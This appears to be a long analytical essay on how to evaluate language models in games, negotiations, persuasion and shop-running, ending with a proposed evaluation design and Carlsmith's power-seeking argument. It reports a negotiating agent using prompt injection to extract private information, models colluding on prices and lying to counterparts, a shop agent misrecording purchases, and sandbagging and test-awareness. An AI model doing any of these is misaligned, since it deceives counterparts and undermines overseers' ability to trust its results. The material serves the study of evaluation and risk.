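The rank correlation between chess and poker is 0.16 for the ten models that played both, and the correlation between chess and Werewolf is 0.62 for eight models. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but the best chess player clearly lost money at poker. It folded 44% of its hands when the opponent opened with a raise, far more than the winning players usually did. A tester who wanted to know which model would negotiate best would need to know which game negotiation resembles before choosing which game's results to use.

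The poker results also depend heavily on GPT-5 mini, which accounts for about two thirds of all net losses. Its losses added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the result of each of the other models. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It came third because it won a lot from the opponents it beat, so it might rank lower in a pool without very weak players.

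For the same reason, GPT-5.2's winnings of 46.6 big blinds are mostly a sign of weak opponents. The human professionals in the last section win about five against their usual opponents, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.2 is nine times as good as they are.

### When the better reasoner earns less

In games where both sides can gain or lose together, even comparing two players' winnings can be misleading. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works out to the following game, which is the same for both sides. Each cell shows the player's points.

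| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | −8 | 5 |
| Player chooses B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one player chooses by tossing a coin and the other correctly predicts that it will do so. The second player would average −1.5 points with A and 0.5 with B, so it chooses B. The coin-tosser then averages 3 points. The second player reasoned better and made the best available choice, but still earned much less. A fairer score would compare its 0.5 points with the −1.5 it avoided, not with its opponent's 3.

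Liu and colleagues propose measuring how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, and so on. They had six models, including GPT-4o, play 15 games against one another, then estimated each model's average level from its choices. Each model's estimated level varied little between opponents, although the points it earned varied a lot.

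They take this stability as evidence that the measure is robust. But in the basic version, the models did not know whom they were playing or what the opponent had done before, so they had no reason to play differently. A higher level also isn't always better, because best responding to a level-1 player is a mistake if the opponent is choosing at random.

### Competing vending machines

Opponents also affect one another's results in a market. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which a single model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must handle delays and dishonest suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete for customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed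 a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how fast rivals react. Suppose two vending machines sell snacks that cost $1 each, and at an agreed price of $3 each machine sells 50 a day, for a profit of $100. One cuts its price to $2.80 and sells 80, for a profit of $144. If the other matches the cut the next day, both sell 50 again and earn $90. The first machine gained $44 once but now loses $10 a day, so it is worse off after five days. If the rival takes a month to notice, the first machine gains the extra $44 every day until then. The same strategy can therefore look clever or foolish depending on the pool of opponents.

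A high balance may also include profits that a real institution would forbid. In many countries, competitors who agree on a minimum price break the law, but a test without a regulator doesn't penalise such agreements.

### A negotiation contest between instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a contest that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which met in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers measured how often agents reached a deal, how much value they created and claimed, and what impression they made on the other side.

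GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones claimed more value in the deals they made. One agent had instructions to be ruthless and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it also struggled to claim value. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by working out its aims, its limits and what the other side might want.

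One of the agents best at claiming value used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make the other agent reveal private information. This exploits language models' tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. Walsh notes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The agent's score is therefore good evidence of a weakness in its opponents, but weak evidence of how well it would bargain with people. The same is true of the disguised command's success in the Diplomacy experiments.

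A tester could block such messages and run the tournament again. If the agent then fell to the middle of the ranking, most of its success had come from the trick. But organisations that let agents negotiate for them also need to know how the agents cope with the trick, so it is better to report the two results separately.

### Too easy or too hard

Models can be easier opponents than people because they share habits. In *Game Arena*'s standard chess games, all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so those games tested little else. Their ranking hardly changed when the researchers made them start from 20 different openings. Wang and colleagues found something similar in rock-paper-scissors when they fitted a short program to each player's choices. The programs fitted to the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices well, but the program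 fitted to people predicted the models' choices less well. A tournament between those three models would contain less variety than you would expect from three players, and a mistake they all make might go unexploited.

Models may also concede too readily, as the car sellers did when they knew what the buyer wanted. Suppose a tough negotiator demands 70% of the gains from a deal and a mild one asks for half. If the tough one closes 50% of its negotiations and the mild one closes 90%, they average 35% and 45% of the available gains. Against more compliant opponents, the tough one might close 75% and average 52.5%, while the mild one would average at most 50%. A company that tested against those opponents would choose the tough negotiator, which would then do worse than the mild one against people who walk away.

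A strong model can also be a harder opponent than most people. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with a simple habit might lose to GPT-5.1, which finds such patterns quickly, but not to an average person. So a model that loses to GPT-5.1 could still beat most people.

Both errors can occur in the same match. A model playing the rival's lawyer in the depot case might notice every inconsistency in the company's traffic figures, then accept a poor settlement because the company asked politely. The company's representative would look worse at preparing evidence and better at bargaining than it would against most human lawyers. Averaging its scores for the two skills wouldn't correct either error.

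## People as opponents

Cicero's Diplomacy record comes from games against people, but most of the models in the last section have only played programs or one another. If models can be both easier and harder opponents than people, a tester eventually has to test a model against people.

### Students at the bargaining table

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts six exercises from negotiation courses for business students. Each side gets private instructions stating what every possible term is worth to it and what it gets if the talks fail. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds.

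A side's surplus is what it gains compared with walking away, and the two surpluses together make up the "pie". Suppose a seller could get $300,000 for a shop elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $500,000. Any price in between creates a pie of $200,000. At $380,000, the seller has a surplus of $80,000, or 40% of the pie. The sides can only divide the pie if they are negotiating price alone, but with several terms to negotiate, they can enlarge it by each giving way on the terms that matter less to them.

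| Exercise | What the sides negotiate | Who played it |
|---|---|---|
| Site Purchase | A sale that can't suit both sides at any price | Models, as an entry test |
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Students with students, models with copies of themselves |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with several terms | Different models, and students with GPT-5 |
| IP License | An upfront fee, plus a bonus if regulators approve an invention | Different models |
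| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's work | Different models |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students with GPT-5 |

Of the 232 models that ran reliably, only 149 passed the entry test by walking away from the impossible sale in all six attempts. After further checks and the addition of newer models, 13 took part in the main tests.

When GPT-5 negotiated with a copy of itself on SnyderMed, the two created 96.0% of the largest possible pie on average, compared with 87.4% for 23 pairs of students and 80.0% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues then extended the harness so that, before each message, the model privately updated its notes on the offers and the other side's likely priorities, then wrote a plan for the round. With this change, five models did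 better than the students and none did significantly worse.

These averages leave out negotiations that ended without a verified deal, which were more common with the extended harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 75.4% to 86.0% of the possible pie, but its verified deals fell from 20 out of 20 to 12. If failures are counted as zeros, its average fell to 51.6%. Some failures may be reporting errors, because a deal counts only if both sides report identical terms. Claude Opus 4.5 did benefit from the extended harness. Its average rose to 90.3%, and it closed all 20 deals.

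For cross-play, Zhu and colleagues rated the models with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that uses shares of the pie instead of wins. It predicts that A's share against B will be

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*_A − *θ*_B + *r*)),

where each *θ* is a model's skill and *r* is the advantage that comes from A's role and from who speaks first. GPT-5 came first overall with either harness. With the plain one, the ratings predict that it would take about 64% of the pie from the weakest model and 52% from the runner-up. The order depended on the exercise, though. GPT-5 was first and Claude Opus 4.5 eleventh at haggling over a price, while Opus 4.5 was first and GPT-5 fourth when there were several terms. Opus 4.5 had been among the worst at creating value with its own copy, so creating value and claiming it seem to be partly separate skills.

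GPT-5 was the only model that then negotiated with students. The students played Main Street in 89 sessions at the end of their course and Hire Talent in 55 sessions as a take-home assignment. The table covers the completed deals that Zhu and colleagues selected to balance the conditions.

| | Main Street, plain harness | Main Street, extended harness | Hire Talent, extended harness |
|---|---|---|---|
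| Deals analysed | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-5's share of the pie | 58% | 62% | 46% |
| Students' share | 42% | 38% | 54% |

GPT-5's lead on Main Street is statistically significant with both harnesses, and its results do not differ significantly between them. The students' lead on Hire Talent could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for their share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%.

On Main Street, the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the averages do not separate skill from any advantage of the role. Zhu and colleagues also had no students play Main Street against each other. On Service Quote, the other exercise about a price, the fitted role effect gives one side about 62% of the pie when two equally skilled models negotiate. If Main Street favours the buyer that much, the role could account for GPT-5's whole lead. Swapping the roles, as Zhu and colleagues did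 for Hire Talent, would show whether it does.

Only one of the 13 models, GPT-5, faced students, so it is unknown whether the ranking among models would hold against people. GPT-5's results allow a rough comparison. With the extended harness, it was the top-rated model on Hire Talent, and the ratings imply that it would take about 62% of the pie against an average opponent in the pool. It took 46% against the students, who were evidently harder to beat than the average model. The students had just had a lesson on trading one term against another, so other people might have been easier to beat.

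### The same total by different tactics

A score for the players' combined gains can also hide how each side behaved. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. The players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in all, and the people kept their gains from one of their two games as a bonus. Language models and a purpose-built program then played from the same starting positions. Each kind of player played only against its own kind.

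In the three-colour version, the people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The program, which updated its estimates of the others' values after every reply, reached 74% to 80% across the three versions of the game.

People and GPT-4o reached nearly the same total in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the model usually accepted their offers.

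This generosity doesn't show up in a total, because whatever one player gives up, another gains. Suppose Ann values blue chips at 20 cents and Bob values them at 90.

| Ann's offer | Ann gains | Bob gains | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 blue for 1 green | 30 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents |
| 3 blue for 1 green | −10 cents | 220 cents | 210 cents |

The second offer is three times as good for the group but bad for Ann. In a group of three copies, each sometimes plays Ann and sometimes Bob, so the generosity evens out. It might not if a person played Bob, but Qian and colleagues did not put people and models in the same group. Their models also date from 2024, and two newer ones they tried could not reliably propose valid trades. The finding is therefore more useful as a warning about what to measure than as a description of current models.

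### Winning over a listener

The strongest evidence of models outperforming skilled people comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes with a person or a model trying to raise the rating, then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. All the human persuaders except the ordinary online recruits could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

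| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool built around the model that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

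The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics. The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance.

The lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost at once. The restricted models tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Tying with coached champions is still a strong performance, but the result suggests that the unrestricted models' advantage came from how much they wrote. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12, and the number of claims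 closely predicted the size of the shift across the groups. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

The chat rules may have widened the gap, since people could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A lawyer, by contrast, can spend three weeks writing a brief before filing it.

In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The model raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants made a new decision, neither effect was detectable. The shifts in opinion also faded over five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the models and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders.

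A listener in these conversations loses nothing by changing their mind about a policy, and a donor gives up at most a pound, but a rival gains by resisting. The depot company will never convince the owner of the other depot that the permit is a good idea. It can still leave the rival without a good reply, which is a different task from persuasion.

The two tasks can call for opposite styles. Suppose 5% of a speaker's claims are wrong. A case with 37 claims has an 85% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 46% for a case with 12. A listener who can't tell which claims are wrong may find the longer case more impressive, but the rival has a week to check the claims and needs to find only one error to read out at the hearing.

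Persuasion still matters a great deal in contested institutions, because someone other than the rival often makes the decision. Like the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the undecided members of the planning committee have no great stake in the outcome. But the committee hears both sides, whereas nobody in the experiments argued the other side in the same conversation.

### A shop whose customers look for weaknesses

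All of these contests end within about an hour. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much longer one, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulations, restocked the shelves. The customers were Anthropic staff, many of whom enjoyed testing what the model would let them do.

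In the first phase, the shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop lost money. Staff talked it into numerous discount codes and got some goods free, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After a joking request made metal cubes popular, it sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

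Pressure from customers did not cause all of these failures. When someone offered the shopkeeper $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic attributed many of the failures to poor tools and instructions, and suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to say yes.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, collect money before ordering, and check suppliers' prices in a browser. It also had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which Anthropic considered one of the most effective changes. Weeks with losses became rare. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and the staff had begun to tire of asking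 for discounts, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

A second agent, appointed as the shopkeeper's boss, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but store credits doubled and refunds tripled. A refund gives up the whole price, not just part of it as a discount does. The boss also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the boss was the same underlying model and shared the shopkeeper's blind spots, so its approval was not an independent check.

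The staff found new approaches. One employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. When the shop held a vote on a name for the boss, one employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire section of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeper accepted this and, after more prompting, announced that the colleague himself had been elected chief executive.

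With the onion contract, the model failed to apply knowledge it may well have had, since the ban is old and often cited as a curiosity of American law. Handling the vote required no legal knowledge, because a shopkeeper only had to ask who had counted the votes.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's agents were running a shop in San Francisco, where one had hired two full-time workers, and a café in Sweden that had passed a labour inspection. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think people could run the vending machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no financial accounts.

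It does describe another attempt by customers to break an agent. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues. The shopkeeper in the naming vote had accepted a claim of authority without proof. Vendo's resistance may not show progress, though, because the forged letter was meant to make improper purchases look official, and models have had a lot of training in refusing those. Even the first shopkeeper, which gave away tungsten, had refused to supply harmful goods. Lichtenberg doesn't mention anyone haggling with Vendo. Its clearest failure came from its workload: it lost track of orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't.

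### Playing differently against a machine

The office staff probably would not have treated a human shopkeeper this way. People choose their tactics partly based on what they believe about their opponent, and they believe different things about machines than about people.

In a guessing game that economists call the beauty contest, a player's best choice depends on how they expect others to reason. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player, who expects random picks averaging 50, should pick 33, and a level-2 player, who expects others to pick 33, should pick 22. If everyone reasons without limit, the only equilibrium is 0. Someone who picks 22 against colleagues and 0 against language models has the same reasoning ability in both games but different expectations of the opponents, and either expectation could be wrong.

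Although the chip traders were anonymous strangers with little reason to be kind, they mostly proposed even swaps, perhaps because they expected other people to reject anything else. Qian and colleagues suggest that people may bargain harder with a model once they learn that it concedes readily. The model's results against people could then worsen even if the model doesn't change.

A test should therefore record what the human players believed about their opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI, which makes the comparison between persuaders cleaner. But a company whose negotiating agent has to identify itself as an AI would need results from people who know they are dealing with one.

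### What people bring, and what it costs

Most importantly, people remember earlier meetings. In a Blotto game, two campaigns each divide 12 workers among three districts without seeing the other's choice, and whoever sends more workers to a district wins it. A model that always sends four to each district can't lose all three, and its choice looks sensible. But a person who has noticed the habit can send five, five and two, and win two districts every time. The model could answer with six, three and three, but only if it also remembers the person's earlier choices. The PieArena students had one negotiation each per exercise, so they had no chance to learn GPT-5's habits, whereas the Anthropic staff had months and shared their discoveries.

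People can also check claims outside the conversation. In PieArena's cross-play, judges found that one model made 6 false claims per 100 messages when negotiating several terms and 47 when haggling over a price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stories about costs and rival quotes are easy to invent because the other side can't verify them. Across the deals with several terms, the side that lied more got a slightly larger share. A real homeowner could call another contractor, and a lie that helps in a closed chat might then end the negotiation.

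People can also join forces against a player, as the two colleagues did in the naming vote, or refuse to deal. Seven of the 89 Main Street sessions and four of the 55 Hire Talent sessions ended with no agreement. The table above leaves these sessions out of its averages, which excludes the people who resisted most.

Measuring all this is expensive. With 40 deals, the interval for the students' share on Hire Talent is about 9 points either side of the average. Narrowing it to 3 points either side would take nearly 380 deals for one exercise and one model, and ranking all 13 models with that precision would take almost 5,000. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour.

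The people who take part in these studies are rarely the ones a model would face in practice. PieArena's participants came from one elite American business school. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators, which supports using students, but a planning lawyer knows things about planning committees that business students don't. Anthropic's staff know more than almost anyone about how to mislead Claude, and they also had no need to steal from the fridge.

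The stakes are also low. The students competed for course credit and a $200 lottery, and the chip traders took home about $12 on average. Raising them soon becomes an ethical problem, because an agent that bargains badly, or too well, over a person's wages or benefits does real harm. Andon Labs deals with this by employing the shop workers itself, at guaranteed pay, so nobody's living depends on the agent's judgement alone. Persuasion research also produces records of what changed people's minds, which could be used to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues keep most of their transcripts private partly for this reason.

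### Models in place of people

Having a language model play the person is cheaper, and several of the tests in law and administration do this. Whether the model behaves enough like a person depends on which behaviour the test relies on.

The chip game is a useful check because people and models started from identical positions. A researcher who used GPT-4o to predict people's total gains in the three-colour game would have been off by only three percentage points, but would have been badly misled about which offers people make and how they respond to lopsided ones. The simulated advisers in the Taiwan crisis game were also too uniform, making much the same choices whether the researchers described them as pacifists or sociopaths.

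That last fault is serious for testing, since variety among opponents often makes them difficult to deal with. Suppose half of all customers refuse any offer that gives them less than 40% of the gains, and the other half accept 20% or more. The average threshold is 30%. A simulation that gives every customer this average threshold would produce these results.

| Agent offers the customer | Agent's average gain, simulated customers | Agent's average gain, real customers |
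|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

An agent tuned on the simulation would offer customers 30% of the gains and expect to keep 70%. Real customers would reject half of these offers, so the agent would average 35%. It would have earned 60% by offering 40%.

Training on records of human behaviour can help, as it did for the style of Diplomacy messages. A tester can also check a simulation against a small human sample before relying on it. For Main Street, that would mean giving a model the students' instructions and checking whether it sells to GPT-5 at similar prices and walks away about as often as they did. A simulation that passed would still only imitate students in one negotiation. The Anthropic staff got the most out of the shopkeeper with requests that nobody had thought of before, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on old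 transcripts to come up with new ones.

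## An evaluation that separates the two abilities, and what its result supports

The studies so far used exams, contests, invented rules or supplied procedures. A single experiment can combine all four, so that the same model answers questions about an institution and then has to win something in it.

### Five arms

The evaluation can use planning permission disputes like the depot case. A tester prepares many disputes set in real towns and many in invented towns with different rules. For each kind of town, the model answers questions about the rules in some tests. In others it represents the company, from the first survey to the appeal, against a rival that reacts to what it does. This gives four arms, or groups of tests run under the same conditions. In a fifth arm, the model represents the company in real towns and is given the route, a checked list of the documents, offices, consents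 and deadlines the case requires.

The model receives the full rules for both the real and the invented towns, even if it learned the real ones in training. Otherwise, the comparison would mix recalling rules with reading them. With both sets provided, any advantage in the real towns has to come from other things it learned in training, such as past disputes, local customs and common tactics.

The supplied route can't be complete, because the rival's reactions would soon make a fixed plan out of date. It therefore lists only the steps the applicant must take regardless of what the rival does. It leaves out when to answer an objection and what to concede.

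A play counts as a success if the company gets the permit, keeps it on appeal and breaks no rules. The last condition can change results a lot. Vasudevan and colleagues cite earlier research on τ-bench, a test in which agents help simulated users, that found hidden breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

### Putting the scores on one scale

An exam mark of 88% and a win rate of 40% are hard to compare, because guessing earns some marks in an exam and even experts lose disputes. Testers can place each score between a naive baseline and an expert:

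scaled score = (model − baseline) / (expert − baseline).

Suppose guessing gets 25% of the questions right and planning lawyers get 95%. A model that gets 88% scores (88 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 0.90. In the disputes, the baseline could be a script that files every form on time and ignores the rival. If the script wins 10% of disputes, lawyers win 70% and the model wins 40%, the model scores 0.50.

Although both scores use the same scale, a gain of a tenth of a point on the questions isn't necessarily equivalent to the same gain in play, because the first might take an afternoon of reading and the second years of practice. It is therefore safer to compare two question scores, or two play scores, than to compare a question score with a play score.

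The choice of expert matters most in the invented towns, where nobody has any experience. Suppose the model wins 34% of disputes there. If lawyers win 70%, as they do in real towns, the model scores 0.40. If the lawyers win only 60% because the rules are new to them, the model scores 0.48, and most of the apparent drop from its score in real towns disappears. Testers could reduce this problem by letting the lawyers practise in the invented towns until they stop improving.

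For small games, a calculated equilibrium can replace the human expert. Shadarevian and colleagues also compared games with different stakes by dividing each game's margins by the standard deviation of its payoff under random play. This requires no expert, but because the scale comes from random play, the result doesn't show how far a player is from playing well.

### What the differences estimate

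All the scores in this example are invented.

| Arm | Scaled score |
|---|---|
| Questions, real towns | 0.90 |
| Questions, fictional towns | 0.85 |
| Play, real towns | 0.50 |
| Play, fictional towns | 0.40 |
| Play, real towns, route supplied | 0.75 |

The model's playing score is 0.10 higher in the real towns, which estimates how much its memories help it play there. They help less with questions, where the difference is 0.05. Supplying the route raises its playing score in real towns from 0.50 to 0.75, so it lost 0.25 when it had to find the route itself. The lawyers score another 0.25 higher. This remaining gap covers execution (mistakes in carrying out the steps it was given) and opposition (losses to the rival's tactics).

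The tester can separate execution from opposition by adding a passive rival, which files one standard objection and then does nothing. The next table adds two more invented scores for real towns.

| | Passive rival | Adaptive rival |
|---|---|---|
| No route | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Route supplied | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With the route and a passive rival, the model scores 0.10 below the lawyers because of poor execution. An adaptive rival lowers its score by another 0.15 when it has the route and by 0.20 when it doesn't, perhaps because a model still looking for the right office attends less to the other side. The losses from having to find the route and from facing opposition therefore depend on each other, so a tester who reports only one figure for each should state the conditions it came from.

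### Models and people as a separate factor

Each play arm can use model rivals, human rivals or both, but the tester needs a new baseline and a new expert score for each kind, because one kind may be harder to beat. Suppose the model wins 40% of disputes against models and 30% against people, lawyers win 70% against models and 50% against people, and the script wins 10% against either. The model then scores 0.50 against both kinds of rival, even though it wins less often against people.

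A lower scaled score against people would be more informative, because it would suggest that some of the model's wins depended on weaknesses that people don't share, such as obeying instructions hidden in a message.

### How many plays

If the script always lost and the lawyers always won, the scaled score would equal the win rate. To tell two win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, each arm then needs about

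*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

plays. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 0.50 and 0.40, *n* is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| Comparison | Scores | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Real play with and without the route | 0.75 and 0.50 | 55 |
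| Play in real and fictional towns | 0.50 and 0.40 | 385 |
| Questions on real and fictional towns | 0.90 and 0.85 | 683 |
| Help from recall in play and in questions | 0.10 and 0.05 | about 2,220 |

Measuring how much having to find the route lowers performance takes 110 disputes, which makes it by far the cheapest comparison to run. Since human opponents are expensive, a tester might use them only for this comparison and use models for the rest. Few testers could afford to show that recall improves play more than it improves answers.

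These are minimum figures. If a script wins 10% of plays and lawyers win 70%, scores of 0.50 and 0.40 correspond to win rates of 40% and 34%. Telling those rates apart takes about 1,010 plays per arm.

Repeating a dispute also adds less information than playing a new one. In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 47 cases three times each, for a total of 141 runs. Because of this repetition, the margin of error on its pass rate was almost 11 percentage points, compared with about 8 if the runs had been independent. The 141 runs were therefore only as precise as about 85 independent ones. If the results from three plays of each depot dispute were equally correlated, the tester would need about 640 plays per arm instead of 385.

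The number of towns also matters. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked their models on random sets of 12 games, the rankings had a median correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all 50 games. A dozen towns might similarly be enough to rank models that differ widely, but a comparison of one real town with one invented town could mostly reflect the quirks of those two.

### What else could produce the same numbers

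**Ceiling and floor effects.** If the exam is so easy that a model scores 0.99 on one version and 0.98 on the other, the model could rely heavily on recall without it making much difference to the result. Play can also be too hard. On nine of the hard cases in BABA-Bench, no model got a strict pass, so those cases can't show which of two models is better.

**Weak harnesses.** A model needs hardly any software to answer a question, but to handle a dispute lasting months it needs notes, a calendar and a way to send documents. A poor harness therefore lowers the play scores but not the question scores, which looks the same as a gap between knowing and doing. A poor harness can also affect one kind of play score more than another. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced Muse Spark 1.2's reasoning setting, the share of runs that reached every outcome fell by 8.5 points, but the share that also followed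 the rules fell by 27. Running the test with at least two harnesses, one of them improved by people who want the model to win, gives some idea of how much the score depends on the software.

**Models that hold back or recognise the test.** A model may deliberately perform worse, which is called sandbagging. In April 2025, OpenAI made sandbagging a research category, among capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. A model may also behave differently when it realises it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both problems in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that this model's awareness of being evaluated had risen a lot, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

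In the crossed design, this problem could distort the estimate of recall, because an invented town looks more like a test than a real one. Suppose the model suspects a test in half of the fictional disputes and none of the real ones, and suspicion lowers its score by 0.20 in those disputes. That would produce the whole difference of 0.10. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A model may also avoid bluffs and threats because its developer trained it to be honest, and so lose some disputes that it had the ability to win.

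**Unequal difficulty.** Claude Opus 5 passed 74.1% of its runs on BABA-Bench's easiest cases and 29.0% on the hardest. Moving a fifth of all the cases from the easiest group to the hardest would lower its score by 9 points, almost as much as the difference the example attributes to recall. Matching the two sets of towns by the number of steps in the shortest known route would help reduce any difference in difficulty. In BABA-Bench, the length of the verified route predicted the pass rate better (a correlation of −0.69) than a difficulty score Vasudevan and colleagues designed for the purpose (−0.58). The changed-rule controls, such as describing both sets of rules at the same length, apply here too.

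### Three properties in an argument about risk

Some arguments that AI could be catastrophic depend on abilities like these. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers systems that might seek power over people because power is useful for many objectives. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. This is the difference between friction and opposition, with the AI system as the opponent. He focuses on systems with three properties.

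Carlsmith says a system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Playing against people is the most relevant test, but the expert at the top of the scale would have to be among the best alive, and winning planning permits gives little power. The persuasion experiments come closer, since the models beat champion debaters, though only when they could write more and faster. Carlsmith also allows the system to consist of many smaller ones working together, so testing one model alone may miss what a group could do.

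*Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it produces the plan to promote its objectives, so a plan written in answer to an exam question is poor evidence of agentic planning. Play without the route is better evidence because the model has to make a plan and carry it out, whereas with the route it mostly has to carry one out. Play in fictional towns is better still, since a model can win in a familiar place by repeating familiar moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that few chess studies had examined explicit planning. Agentic planning is not rare, however, and Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as an agentic planner.

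AlphaGo lacks the third property, *strategic awareness*, because it models only the game of Go. A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could say about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that understanding in its plans. Questions can test whether a model has this understanding, but not whether it uses it to plan. The five arms don't test that either, unless the tester adds an opportunity to gain power. For example, the tester could let the company get an ally appointed to the planning committee, which would help it little in this dispute but a great deal in later ones. A model that sought the appointment because of the later disputes would show some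 awareness of what power is worth in that town. If a model didn't seek it, it may have either missed the opportunity or declined it.

At the corresponding point in its argument, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a narrower condition called situational awareness, which means that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This knowledge would also let a model recognise the test, so the models that matter most to the argument may be the hardest to measure.

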